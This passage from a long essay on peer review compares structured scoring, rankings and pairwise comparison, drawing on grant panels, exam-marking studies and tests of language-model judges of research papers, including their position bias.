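| Have the authors clearly stated the limitations? | 67% |
| Have the authors clearly emphasised the strengths? | 64% |
| Would changes to tables or figures help? | 64% |
| Could others replicate the work from the description? | 60% |
| Are the objectives and rationale clear? | 58% |
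| Would language editing help? | 58% |
| Do the data support the interpretation and conclusions? | 53% |
| Are the statistics appropriate and well described? | 52% |

These percentages include agreement by chance. On the question about language editing, two reviewers who each say yes half the time would agree on 50% of manuscripts without reading them. If both say yes at any other equal rate, chance agreement is higher, so 58% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.16. For the open questions, Malički and Mehmani also counted two reviewers as agreeing when both asked for changes, even if the changes were different.

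A fair test would randomly assign reviewers of the same manuscripts to a structured or a free-form review and compare their recommendations. Malički and Mehmani call for further studies of such effects. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports a randomized trial, but the trial varied the feedback that grant reviewers received, not the review form. In *Structured reviews pilot in mSphere*, Imperiale (2024) announced a six-month pilot at a microbiology journal in which every reviewer would answer set questions and also write an ordinary review. Without a group that writes only ordinary reviews, such a pilot can show whether editors and reviewers like the questions, but not whether the questions increase agreement.

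### How criteria become one verdict

A decision needs one verdict, so someone has to combine the criteria. Combining them could reduce error in the same way as averaging several reviewers, but only if reviewers judge the criteria separately. In a halo effect, a reviewer's general impression of a work influences every criterion score. If the errors on $k$ criteria each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in their average has variance

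$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr).$$

When four criteria are scored with independent errors, the error variance of their average is a quarter of that of a single score, but it rises to 78% if the errors have a correlation of 0.7. In that case, the average of the four scores is hardly more reliable than one score.

Reviewers also weight the criteria differently. The chairs of AAAI 2013 tried to prevent this with a fixed rule, which many reviewers ignored. Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the rule from the reviews. Let $x_{ia}$ be reviewer $i$'s criteria scores for paper $a$, and let $y_{ia}$ be the same reviewer's overall recommendation. The method searches for a function $f$ that never falls when a criterion score rises and that minimises

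$$\left\{\sum_i \left[\sum_a |y_{ia} - f(x_{ia})|^p\right]^{q/p}\right\}^{1/q}.$$

A higher $p$ gives more weight to a reviewer's largest deviations from the function, and a higher $q$ gives more weight to the reviewers who deviate most overall.

No answer key exists for choosing $p$ and $q$, so Noothigattu and colleagues set three requirements:

- If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the function must return it.
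- If one paper's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as high as another's at every position, the function must not give it a lower value.
- Reviewers must not be able to pull the function closer to their own views by misreporting them.

They prove that only $p = q = 1$ satisfies all three. With these values, the function returns the median recommendation. Suppose three reviewers give a paper identical criteria scores but recommend a 4, a 5 and a 9. The median is 5 and the mean is 6. The reviewer who thinks the paper deserves a 9 could raise the mean to 6.33 by reporting a 10, but the median would stay at 5.

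The theorem assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that all of them agree on the criteria scores, which never happens at a large conference. The method still works without these assumptions. Noothigattu and colleagues applied it to 9,197 reviews from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and the papers it selected overlapped 79.2% with those the conference had accepted. They consider the changes in which papers were selected arguably an improvement. The overlap alone cannot show this, since the conference could also consider discussions and other information outside the scores.

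Kitch and Shah's analysis of ICLR 2026 reviews uses the same idea with squared errors, so the guarantee against misreporting does not cover it. That would matter if ICLR used the function to make decisions, but they use it mainly to describe reviewers' preferences.

They also tested whether a weighted sum was enough. Their method can pull the learned function towards a weighted sum by any chosen amount, and they picked the amount that best predicted ratings in reviews held back from the fitting. The best amount was zero, and a pure weighted sum gave the worst predictions of all the options. A form that adds up points would therefore misrepresent how this community judges papers.

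Contribution was the best predictor of the overall rating, but this does not prove that reviewers base the rating on the criteria. A reviewer may settle on a rating first and then choose criteria scores that justify it. In that case, the learned function describes how reviewers explain their verdicts, and replacing the ratings with its output would do little to make the verdicts fairer.

Small differences in the final rating can change many decisions. In Kitch and Shah's simplified model, which accepts 29% of papers, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper changed their rating by one step, which shifts the average of four reviews by half a point. This figure makes most sense if all the chosen reviewers move towards the cutoff, because about 30% of papers would be within half a point of it if average ratings were normally distributed with the spread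 seen in 2026. If the reviewers were equally likely to move in either direction, only about 15% of decisions would flip.

The learned function can also flag unusual reviews without determining any outcome. In about 1% of reviews, the rating differed by more than 3 points from the one the community's function would give for the same criteria scores. According to Kitch and Shah, programme chairs at past conferences have alerted area chairs to such reviews so that the area chairs could watch them more closely.

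### Agreement on what is easy to check

Low reliability limits how accurate scores can be. If reviewers' errors are random, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. That limit is 0.58 for a reliability of 0.34 and 0.78 for a reliability of 0.61. Reliable scores can still lack validity, the extent to which they measure what they are supposed to. A form can even raise agreement while lowering validity.

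Average agreement across Elsevier's nine questions was 61%. Dropping the questions about statistics and interpretation would raise it to 63%, but reviewers would no longer be asked whether the analysis is sound or whether the data support the conclusions.

The investigator criterion poses the same problem for funders. Forscher and colleagues point out that counting publications is reliable but not necessarily valid, and that it favours applicants who produce many papers and proposals, whatever the quality of each project.

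In January 2025 the NIH simplified its criteria for most research project grants. Reviewers now give one score for the importance of the research, which combines significance and innovation, and another for rigour and feasibility, which covers the approach. They no longer score the investigators and the environment, and only judge whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for the project. They still give an overall impact score, but no formula links it to the other judgments. One of the NIH's aims was to reduce the influence of applicants' and institutions' reputations.

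The reform removed the numerical score for the criterion on which Forscher and colleagues had found the most agreement. If reputation had also been helping reviewers agree on overall impact, agreement might fall even as decisions improve. Comparing reliability before and after 2025 therefore could not show whether the reform worked.

Some disagreement also arises because editors deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise. Bornmann and colleagues cite researchers who see too much agreement as a sign that an editor has chosen reviewers who are too similar. A statistician and a biologist may give a paper different scores because each sees problems the other misses. A form that asks both the same questions can ensure that neither overlooks the basics, but it may also leave less room for their specialist knowledge.

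Testing the validity of reviews requires comparing them with an outside outcome, and the results so far are discouraging. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* found no association between reviewers' recommendations and later citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports a weak link between scores and the later productivity of funded projects. Both results are limited by the narrow range of quality that Erosheva and colleagues describe, since rejected applications have no productivity to measure and a journal's rejected manuscripts may never be published.

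*The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* used a different outcome, retractions, to compare journals whose reviewers fill in a form or checklist, journals that only suggest guiding questions, and journals that give no guidance. Retractions were more common after review with guiding questions than after either alternative. If structure itself prevented bad papers, retractions should have been most common at journals without guidance. The pattern more likely reflects differences between the journals, especially as the effect varied strongly by field.

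## Studies that collected both scores and rankings from the same judges

To compare scores with rankings fairly, researchers need both from the same judges, or at least from similar judges assessing similar work. The studies closest to the review of finished research are those of grant panels that scored proposals and then ranked them. The larger experiments used school examinations, and their researchers also timed the judges and compared the results with students' other marks.

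### Score, then rank

In 2020 the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organises peer review for funders, added a ranking step to its panels. *A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) describes one panel of 12 reviewers and 28 proposals. The reviewers discussed the proposals and scored each from 1 (best) to 5, in steps of 0.1. Once the scores were locked, the institute asked each reviewer to rank the six proposals they most wanted to see funded, and ten did so. The programme usually funded about three proposals from a panel of this size. The institute asked for twice that number so that the rankings would also cover proposals just below the funding line.

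Gallo and colleagues combined the scores and rankings using the Mallows–Binomial model from Pearce and Erosheva's *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022). Each proposal $j$ has a quality $p_j$ between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The model uses scores converted to whole numbers from 0 to $M$ (here 40). A reviewer's score $x_j$ follows a binomial distribution with mean $Mp_j$, as if the reviewer had tossed $M$ coins, each with probability $p_j$ of landing heads, and reported the number of heads.

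Let $\pi_0$ be the order of the proposals by quality, and let $d(\pi, \pi_0)$ be the number of pairs that a reviewer's ranking $\pi$ puts the other way round. If the reviewer ranked only some proposals, pairs of unranked proposals don't count. The probability of a reviewer's ranking and scores together is

$$P(\pi, x) = \frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\pi, \pi_0)}}{\psi(\theta)} \times \prod_j \binom{M}{x_j} p_j^{x_j} (1-p_j)^{M-x_j}.$$

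The first part is the Mallows model for rankings. Each reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by $e^{-\theta}$, so a high $\theta$ means that the reviewers' rankings agree closely. The constant $\psi(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

The qualities appear in both parts of the model, but the ranking part depends only on their order. Pearce and Erosheva show that, for any given order, the best-fitting qualities come from isotonic regression on the average scores, the same calculation as in the isotonic mechanism. Here, however, the reviewers supply the order, and the fitted order differs from their rankings if the scores contradict them strongly enough.

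In one of Gallo and colleagues' invented examples, 16 reviewers rate three proposals from 0 (best) to 4 and then rank them.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers 1–8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Reviewers 9–16 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | |

Proposals 1 and 2 have the same average score, so the scores alone give both a quality of 0.5/4, or 0.125. All 16 reviewers ranked the proposals 1, 2, 3. These rankings would be $e^{16\theta}$ times less likely if the true order were 2, 1, 3, because every reviewer would have reversed a pair, so the model puts proposal 1 first. It keeps both qualities at 0.125, apart from a tiny amount added to proposal 2 to mark the order, so a funder can see that the proposals are almost tied. However, that near-tie comes entirely from the scores, and a five-step scale can be too coarse to show real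 differences.

Scores and rankings can also conflict. In another example, where lower scores are better, seven reviewers give proposals 1 and 2 scores of 0 and 1, seven give them 1 and 0, and two give them 3 and 0. The first 14 reviewers all rank proposal 1 higher, including the seven who gave it the worse score. Proposal 2 has the better average score, 0.44 against 0.81, but the model gives both proposals a quality of 0.156 and ranks proposal 1 first. The scores favour proposal 2 by a likelihood ratio of only about 3, while the rankings favour proposal 1 by a ratio in the tens of millions.

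Gallo and colleagues treat the two reviewers who gave proposal 1 a 3 as outliers, and consider it an advantage that they have little influence on the model's results. But those two may have been the only reviewers to notice a serious flaw, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether they were.

### What changed on real panels

On the real panel, the combined model changed the ranking little. It separated two proposals that had tied for seventh place and moved another from ninth to twelfth, but the first six places stayed the same. Proposals 19 and 25, tied for second place on average score, remained tied because half the reviewers preferred one and half preferred the other.

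The estimated certainty changed more. Gallo and colleagues repeatedly drew a new set of reviewers at random from the panel, refitted the model and counted how often each proposal came first, second and so on.

| Chance of a place among the best | Proposal 17 | Proposal 19 | Proposal 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one, scores only | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Top one, scores and rankings | 57.6% | 32.8% | 9.6% |
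| Top two, scores only | 100% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Top two, scores and rankings | 82.6% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Top three, scores only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Top three, scores and rankings | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Adding the rankings made the winner much less certain. This is probably more realistic, since proposal 17 led by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and the resampling treats the reviewers' scores as independent even though they discussed the proposals before scoring them. The rankings would make little practical difference to a funder. With money for three proposals, it would choose the same three with or without the rankings, and with money for two, the choice between proposals 19 and 25 would still be nearly even.

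Gallo and colleagues had no later outcomes, such as the results of the funded projects, so they could not check whether the combined order was better. They also had no second panel to test whether it was more repeatable. Before ranking the proposals, reviewers saw a list of the panel's average scores. A reviewer who copied the top six from that list would have added no information, but the model would have counted the ranking as new evidence.

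The model also doesn't account for some reviewers being more lenient than others. This matters little on a panel where nearly everyone scores every proposal, but it would matter more at a conference, where each reviewer scores only a few of the papers.

Pearce and Erosheva studied another of the institute's 2020 panels, with nine reviewers and 18 proposals. For each of the seven reviewers who sent a ranking, they counted the pairs of proposals that the reviewer had ranked in one order and scored in the other. The counts were 2, 4, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 22, which they call substantial. But a top-six ranking of 18 proposals orders 87 pairs, so the median reviewer contradicted their own scores on about 6% of them, or slightly more if tied scores are left out. One reviewer accounted for 40% of all the contradictions.

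Some contradictions may be changes of mind, since reviewers scored each proposal in turn and ranked them only after discussing them all. They also scored openly but ranked privately, so the rankings may include opinions they preferred not to defend in front of colleagues. Even with both kinds of data, the order remained uncertain near the funding line. If the institute could fund six proposals, Pearce and Erosheva would choose four with confidence and pick the other two from a group of three, perhaps by lottery.

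The NIH tested a similar procedure on 836 applications. In *Testing of 2 Application Ranking Approaches at the National Institutes of Health*, Nakamura, Rubinstein and colleagues report that reviewers on 32 panels ranked the ten best applications after each meeting. The rankings often contradicted the scores. Reviewers generally agreed on the best two or three applications but disagreed more about those with poorer scores. Most liked ranking but were more hesitant to recommend that the NIH adopt it.

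In a second pilot, with 1,371 applications, the NIH kept the scores but let reviewers add or subtract half a point. This halved the number of ties, and 72% of the reviewers surveyed recommended it. An organiser who only wants fewer ties can therefore use a finer scale instead of ranking. Nakamura and colleagues did not test in either pilot whether the newly separated applications were in the right order.

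### Comparing students' essays in pairs

Education researchers have studied these questions more thoroughly, under the name of comparative judgment. Judges see two pieces of student work at a time and choose the better one, and software estimates a quality for each piece, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. The standard measure of reliability is called scale separation reliability:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{V - E}{V},$$

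where $V$ is the variance of the estimated qualities and $E$ is their average squared standard error. It describes a scale built from all the judges' decisions. The fair comparison is therefore with the average of several markers, not with a single marker.

Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) combined 49 assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*. Each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. If research papers needed as many comparisons as student work, reaching 0.70 for the 1,678 submissions to NeurIPS 2014 would take about 10,000 comparisons, at 12 per submission and two submissions per comparison. Judges who read both papers afresh each time would do about 20,000 readings, while the conference collected about 6,000 scores.

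Ofqual, which regulates examinations in England, tested whether judges agree more when they rank, using answers to three history questions. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, Holmes, Black and Morin gave 12 to 15 examiners 60 answers to each question. The examiners ranked all 60, using six or seven extra answers of known quality as reference points. They also compared 60 pairs online. In a parallel study, a smaller, partly overlapping team had marked the answers in the usual way.

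| Average rank correlation | Ranking | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| With the principal examiner's order | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Between two examiners | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Rank correlations ignore leniency, so this test shows only whether examiners order the answers better when they rank them, and there was no sign that they do. The test may have missed a small benefit, because most of the examiners who ranked the answers had not marked that paper before. The few who had marked it agreed somewhat more with the principal examiner (0.66 against 0.58), although this difference could also be due to chance.

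Ranking took about as long as marking, and the full set of paired comparisons took much longer. Holmes and colleagues found evidence that fewer comparisons would have been enough. According to Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers' workload*, their report concludes that paired comparison can predict as accurately as double marking in significantly less time.

An experiment with English essays gave a result less favourable to paired comparison. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) used 150 essays that examiners had both marked and compared in separate studies. According to a summary by Holmes and colleagues, paired comparisons predicted students' results on related tests about as well as double marking did, but they took 23.5 minutes per essay, compared with 14 for double marking.

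Benton and Gallacher also tested whether comparing essays directly improves the judgments. They took the pairs from the comparison study, matched each judge with one of 17 markers, and used that marker's scores to decide which essay won. The resulting scale predicted the students' other results at least as well as the scale from real comparisons. This contradicts the idea that people judge two works more accurately by comparing them directly than by scoring each one. The Mechanical Turk experiments with circles and piano notes supported that idea, but judging a paper is much more like judging an essay than like judging circles or notes. Benton and Gallacher attribute the high reliability of comparative judgment mainly to the number of people who judge each essay.

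### What the same hours buy

In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested pairwise comparison, ranking and a short rubric against each other on 450 English essays from GCSEs, the examinations that students in England usually take at 16. They divided the essays into three sets with the same distribution of marks and used a different set for each method, so that examiners couldn't save time by recognising an essay. Fifteen examiners compared pairs from one set and ranked packs of ten essays from another. Ten of them scored the third set with the short rubric, giving each essay a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy.

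The examiners took an average of 3.7 minutes to compare a pair, 30.6 minutes to rank a pack and 3.1 minutes to score an essay with the short rubric. Ordinary marking with a detailed rubric takes about 8.9 minutes per essay. The table shows what various amounts of judging would achieve. The last column is the correlation with the student's mark on a similar essay in another examination.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
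|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rubric | 1 | 149 | 0.50–0.73 (from earlier studies) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Short rubric | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Pairs | 6 | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Short rubric | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Packs of ten | 5 | 255 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Three examiners can score an essay with the short rubric in the time one examiner needs with the detailed one. Pairwise comparison took almost twice as long as the three short-rubric scores to reach the same correlation of 0.71. Examiners read faster when comparing, at about 1.8 minutes per essay, but each comparison gives so little information that every essay needed ten readings instead of three.

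The packs have high reliability but the lowest correlations. The essays themselves may be part of the reason, because ordinary marks also predicted least well for that set. The reliability figure may also be too high. A ranking of ten essays implies 45 comparisons that are not independent, and Holmes and colleagues mention that treating them as independent inflates the reliability.

Walland and Benton advise caution about all these differences. The correlations for the three methods did not differ significantly, and the short rubric's reliability is on a different scale from the reliability of pairs and packs. The short rubric with three markers did predict significantly better than single marking, as did pairs with almost 19 comparisons per essay. The examiners also had doubts about replacing marks with comparisons, and in *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*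 they ask for more training and for reassurance that the methods are fair.

### Why adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Adaptive comparative judgment pairs essays of similar estimated quality, because the choice between an excellent essay and a terrible one is predictable and so reveals almost nothing. Early studies reported very high reliability. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and obtained a reliability of 0.97.

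*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* reports that in 2015 Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment identified a problem with the adaptive part of the method. Pairing essays based on their early results can preserve chance differences in those results and make them look like differences in quality.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 100 essays are equally good and judges choose winners by coip flip. In the first round, 50 essays win and 50 lose. If the software then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the record between the two groups stays at 50 to 0, and the Bradley–Terry model will place them far apart even though they are equally good. With random pairing, about 25 of the 50 comparisons in each later round would be between a first-round winner and a first-round loser, and each side would win about half of them. After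 ten rounds, the first-round winners would have won only about 59% of all comparisons between the groups.

Real software makes a less extreme error in the same direction. The error increases $V$, the spread of the estimated qualities, and the reliability formula treats the extra spread as real. An organiser who sees a reliability of 0.97 may then stop collecting comparisons too early.

The essays that Whitehouse and Pollitt studied show how hard it is to detect the inflation by comparison with an outside measure. According to Holmes and colleagues, the estimated qualities correlated at only 0.63 with the essays' ordinary marks. Inflation could explain why this is so far below 0.97, but so could noise in the ordinary marks. If the marks' reliability were 0.5, even a perfect scale could not correlate with them above about 0.71.

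Random pairing removes this cause of inflation, but others remain. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* adds that the measure may also be too high when judges have different ideas of quality or when the works differ little; both conditions are common in research reviewing. A safer check is to divide the judges into two groups at random, estimate a scale from each group's comparisons, and see how well the two scales agree.

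### Telescope time and the value of research

The ALMA radio observatory in Chile, which receives far more requests for observing time than it can grant, uses rankings on a large scale. For most proposals, it asks the applicants to provide a reviewer. Each reviewer ranks ten competing proposals from 1 to 10, and ALMA averages the ranks each proposal receives. Reviewers cannot give two proposals the same rank, but a proposal's rank depends on which others are in its batch. Even if all reviewers agreed perfectly, the rank of an average proposal in a random batch of ten would have a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging over ten reviewers reduces this to about 0.5, which is small on a scale of ten. ALMA previously relied on expert panels and changed the reviewers along with the format, so comparing results from before and after the change cannot show whether ranking itself made reviewers agree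 more or work faster.

In 2022 the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere had several researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, compare pieces of research in pairs and estimate how many times more valuable one was than the other. Such ratios can express large differences that a scale from 1 to 10 would hide, but they are easy to get wrong. A researcher who considers X ten times as valuable as Y, and Y ten times as valuable as Z, should consider X a hundred times as valuable as Z, but may say twenty when asked directly. Sempere's participants gave inconsistent answers of this kind, and their estimates also differed widely from each other's. The ranking can still be consistent when the ratios are not, since X comes first and Z last whether the answer is twenty or a hundred.

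## Tests of AI judges that score papers singly or in pairs

Experts rarely have time for more than a few comparisons each. A language model can compare thousands of pairs for a few dollars, so researchers can use one to see how well the pairwise format works when there are many comparisons.

### Ranking every neutron proposal

The Spallation Neutron Source, a research facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, receives more than 500 proposals for experiments in each application round. At most three experts score each proposal. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) took proposals from 20 past rounds for three of the facility's instruments and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, compare every pair within a round. The model summarised both proposals, compared them and gave its reasons before naming a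 winner or declaring a tie. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a ranking.

The AI's ranking typically had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the experts' ranking, ranging from 0.2 to 0.8 between rounds. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the AI's ranking to break ties in the expert scores, and the expert scores to break ties in the AI's ranking. If the expert scores fell on ten equally common levels and were unrelated to the AI's ranking, breaking the experts' ties this way would still produce a correlation of nearly 0.1.

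Ding and colleagues also checked the rankings against later publications, using the measure

$$M = \frac{\sum_i (1 - R_i)\,N_i}{\sum_i N_i}.$$

Here $R_i$ is a proposal's rank, scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and $N_i$ is the number of publications it led to, with a publication that used $K$ proposals counting as $1/K$ for each. A random ranking would average 0.5. For one instrument, the AI's ranking averaged 0.481 and the experts' 0.474. For another, the AI's averaged 0.542 and the experts' 0.514. The researchers conclude that the AI is no worse than the experts at finding proposals that lead to publications. That is a low standard, because neither ranking did clearly better than chance. The test was also hard, since only accepted proposals could lead to publications.

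The AI was cheaper than expert review. Each comparison cost about half a cent, so comparing all 435 pairs among 30 proposals cost about $2. Having an expert review each proposal once would cost about $1,650 in total, assuming an hour per review.

Ding and colleagues call pairwise comparison "logically superior" to individual scoring, but they did not ask the model for individual scores, so their results cannot show whether comparing proposals helped.

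### Conference papers and their citations

*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, made 3 million comparisons between randomly chosen papers, which cost about $1,350. For the single scores, the same model wrote three reviews of each paper and then combined them into a rating from 1 to 10. Each method then selected as many papers as the conference had accepted.

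| Method of selection | Average citations of selected papers |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 20.00 |
| Pairwise comparisons, with the conference's mix of research areas | 18.97 |
| The conference's own decisions | 19.36 |
| Single ratings | 11.41 |
| Random choice | 8.56 |

Pairwise comparison did much better than single ratings, but the two methods had very different amounts of data. Each paper was in about 840 comparisons, while its single rating was based on three reviews. With only about 1,000 comparisons in total, the pairwise method did little better than random choice. Most single ratings were 6 or 7, so thousands of papers tied and the ratings gave little basis for choosing the best 31%. A finer rating scale might have reduced the ties.

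The model's choices also differed considerably from the conference's. It accepted 41% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, which Zhang and colleagues consider roughly on par with the agreement between the two NeurIPS 2021 committees. But ICLR accepted a larger share of papers than NeurIPS, so more agreement would occur by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement between the model and ICLR has a kappa of 0.14, compared with 0.34 for the two NeurIPS committees.

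Some of the differences were systematic. The model accepted 12% of papers on learning theory, compared with the conference's 50%, and 56% of papers on robotics, compared with the conference's 32%. The papers it ranked highest were more similar to other submissions and more concentrated in a few institutions, with ten institutions producing 37% of them, against 27% of the conference's top papers. Zhang and colleagues compared these patterns only with human decisions, so the pairwise format may not be the cause, and single ratings from the same model could have the same biases.

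### Where single scores won

The website Kurate uses language models to rank new research papers by their likely impact. Its founder, Robert Lauko, presents it as a "paper tournament". *Kurate Paper Rankings* (Oderbolz and Hafner, 2026), a validation report by the consultancy Swiss Economics, found that Kurate's tournaments did worse than asking the models for a score. The report lists Swiss Economics as the contractor but does not identify who commissioned or paid for it.

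Oderbolz and Hafner used 3,854 submissions to ICLR 2026. Kurate's models were GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose training data ended before the reviews became public. For the single score, the models rated each paper from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. For the pairwise methods, they compared each paper with 30 others chosen at random and picked the stronger paper in each pair.

Kurate turned the match results into rankings in two ways. A paper's Win Rate is the share of its matches that it won. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for video games, represents each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean and an uncertainty. A win raises the player's mean, and the increase is larger if the opponent is strong or the player's own skill is still uncertain.

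The table shows each method's rank correlation with the reviewers' average score and with a ranking that sorts papers by the conference's decision and then by average score. The last row compares one randomly chosen reviewer per paper with that paper's other reviewers.

| Method | Average score | Decision, then average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| TrueSkill | 0.52 | 0.55 |
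| Win Rate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| One human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The pairwise methods did no better when papers were compared only with others on the same topic. More matches would not have helped much either, since the correlations hardly rose after about 15 matches per paper. In the assessments of student work that Verhavert and colleagues analysed, 26 to 37 comparisons per piece gave a reliability of 0.90. If Kurate's 30 matches were as reliable, removing all the remaining noise would only raise the correlation from 0.55 to about 0.58. The models' comparisons were therefore converging on an order that matched the reviewers' order less closely than the single scores did.

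The finding that Kurate's single scores match or beat a human reviewer needs the more careful check, because a client with a stake in Kurate would presumably welcome it. The human reviewer was at a slight disadvantage in the first column, because the AI's scores were compared with the average of all reviewers and the human's with the average of the rest, which is noisier. With four reviews per paper, correcting for this would lower the AI's 0.65 to about 0.63, still above the human's 0.57. The finding that single scores beat comparisons is less likely to reflect a client's interests, because it counts against the tournament that Kurate promotes.

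Several differences may explain why Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Kurate's scale had 101 steps, which leaves more room to separate papers than ratings of 6 and 7. Zhang and colleagues also judged success by citations, while Oderbolz and Hafner used reviewers' scores and decisions. The models differed too, which can matter a great deal. In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two research ideas, taken from conference papers on similar topics, had the higher overall rating. GPT-4o was right for 55% of 269 pairs and GPT-5 for 82%. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since GPT-5 could have seen some of the papers or their reviews in training.

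### A model trained to compare

Zhang and colleagues used a general-purpose model. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, instead trained a small model to compare papers, partly by rewarding it when it picked the paper with the higher average review score. The trained model reads only titles and abstracts. To rank a set of papers, it compares 5% of all possible pairs, some chosen for similar topics and some at random, and a Bradley–Terry model combines the results.

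Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.8% over DeepReview-14B, a model twice the size of theirs that was trained to score papers singly. Most of this improvement comes from one of their eight measures, which is based on how many good papers appear among the top 20. On that measure, their model scored 0.71 and DeepReview 0.15. Without it, the average improvement would be about 10%. The two models' full rankings correlated almost equally with the reviewers' scores (rank correlations of 0.409 and 0.401).

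Training raised the share of pairs that the small model ordered correctly from 53% to 64%. But the researchers did not train a version of the model to give single scores, so the comparison with DeepReview does not separate the effect of the format from that of differences in training and design.

Their tests of untrained models come closer to isolating the effect of the format. They ran both Zhang and colleagues' pairwise method and a single-score reviewer from a system called AI Scientist on models from the same three companies.

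| Rank correlation with reviewers' scores | OpenAI | Google | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, single scores | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Neither format has a consistent advantage here.

### Position bias and cycles

A language model's verdict can depend on which paper comes first in the prompt. Researchers call this position bias. In the Bradley–Terry model, it adds a constant $\delta$ to the quality of the first paper:

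$$P(i \succ j \mid i \text{ comes first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_i - w_j + \delta)}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the first of two equally good papers wins 62% of the time. This bias mostly adds noise if the order is random, but it distorts the ranking if some papers always come first. Zheng and colleagues saw this distortion in their model before training, when a paper's rank depended on its identification number in the dataset. They found no significant relationship after training.

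The usual test is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. Averaging the two verdicts also removes most of the bias, but it doubles the number of judgments needed. In the running example, paper 2 is better than paper 3 by one unit and should win 73% of the time. With $\delta = 0.5$, it wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second, for an average of 72%. Ding and colleagues do not report swapping the order of the neutron proposals.

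For *CompareDR*, a benchmark for research reports written by AI systems, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of the two reports in 6,783 judgments by GPT-5.5. The winner changed in 6.5% of cases, and in another 2.4% a win became a tie or a tie became a win. On a smaller set of tasks, the winner changed in 6% of judgments by GPT-5.5, 13% by a DeepSeek model and 15% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A judge who is unsure about a close pair may pick a different winner when the order of the reports is swapped, even without position bias. Such random changes should favour the first and second positions equally often. In a pilot test with Gemini, all 20 reversals on readability favoured the report shown first, which is hard to explain by chance.

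Swapping the order of a pair cannot detect intransitive verdicts, in which a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A judge who flipped a coin for each pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. Wu and colleagues averaged GPT-5.5's verdicts from both orders and found cycles in 34 of 11,305 sets, or 0.3%. GPT-5.5 was therefore very consistent, but not necessarily accurate, because a judge who always preferred the longer report would produce no cycles.

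### Attention to superficial features

Seeing two texts side by side may draw attention to their most visible differences. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Comparative Trap*, using answers to general instructions rather than research papers. They used one dataset of ordinary answers and another of misleading pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not follow it. The table shows how often each model agreed with human judges.

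| | Ordinary answers, single scores | Ordinary answers, pairs | Misleading answers, single scores | Misleading answers, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

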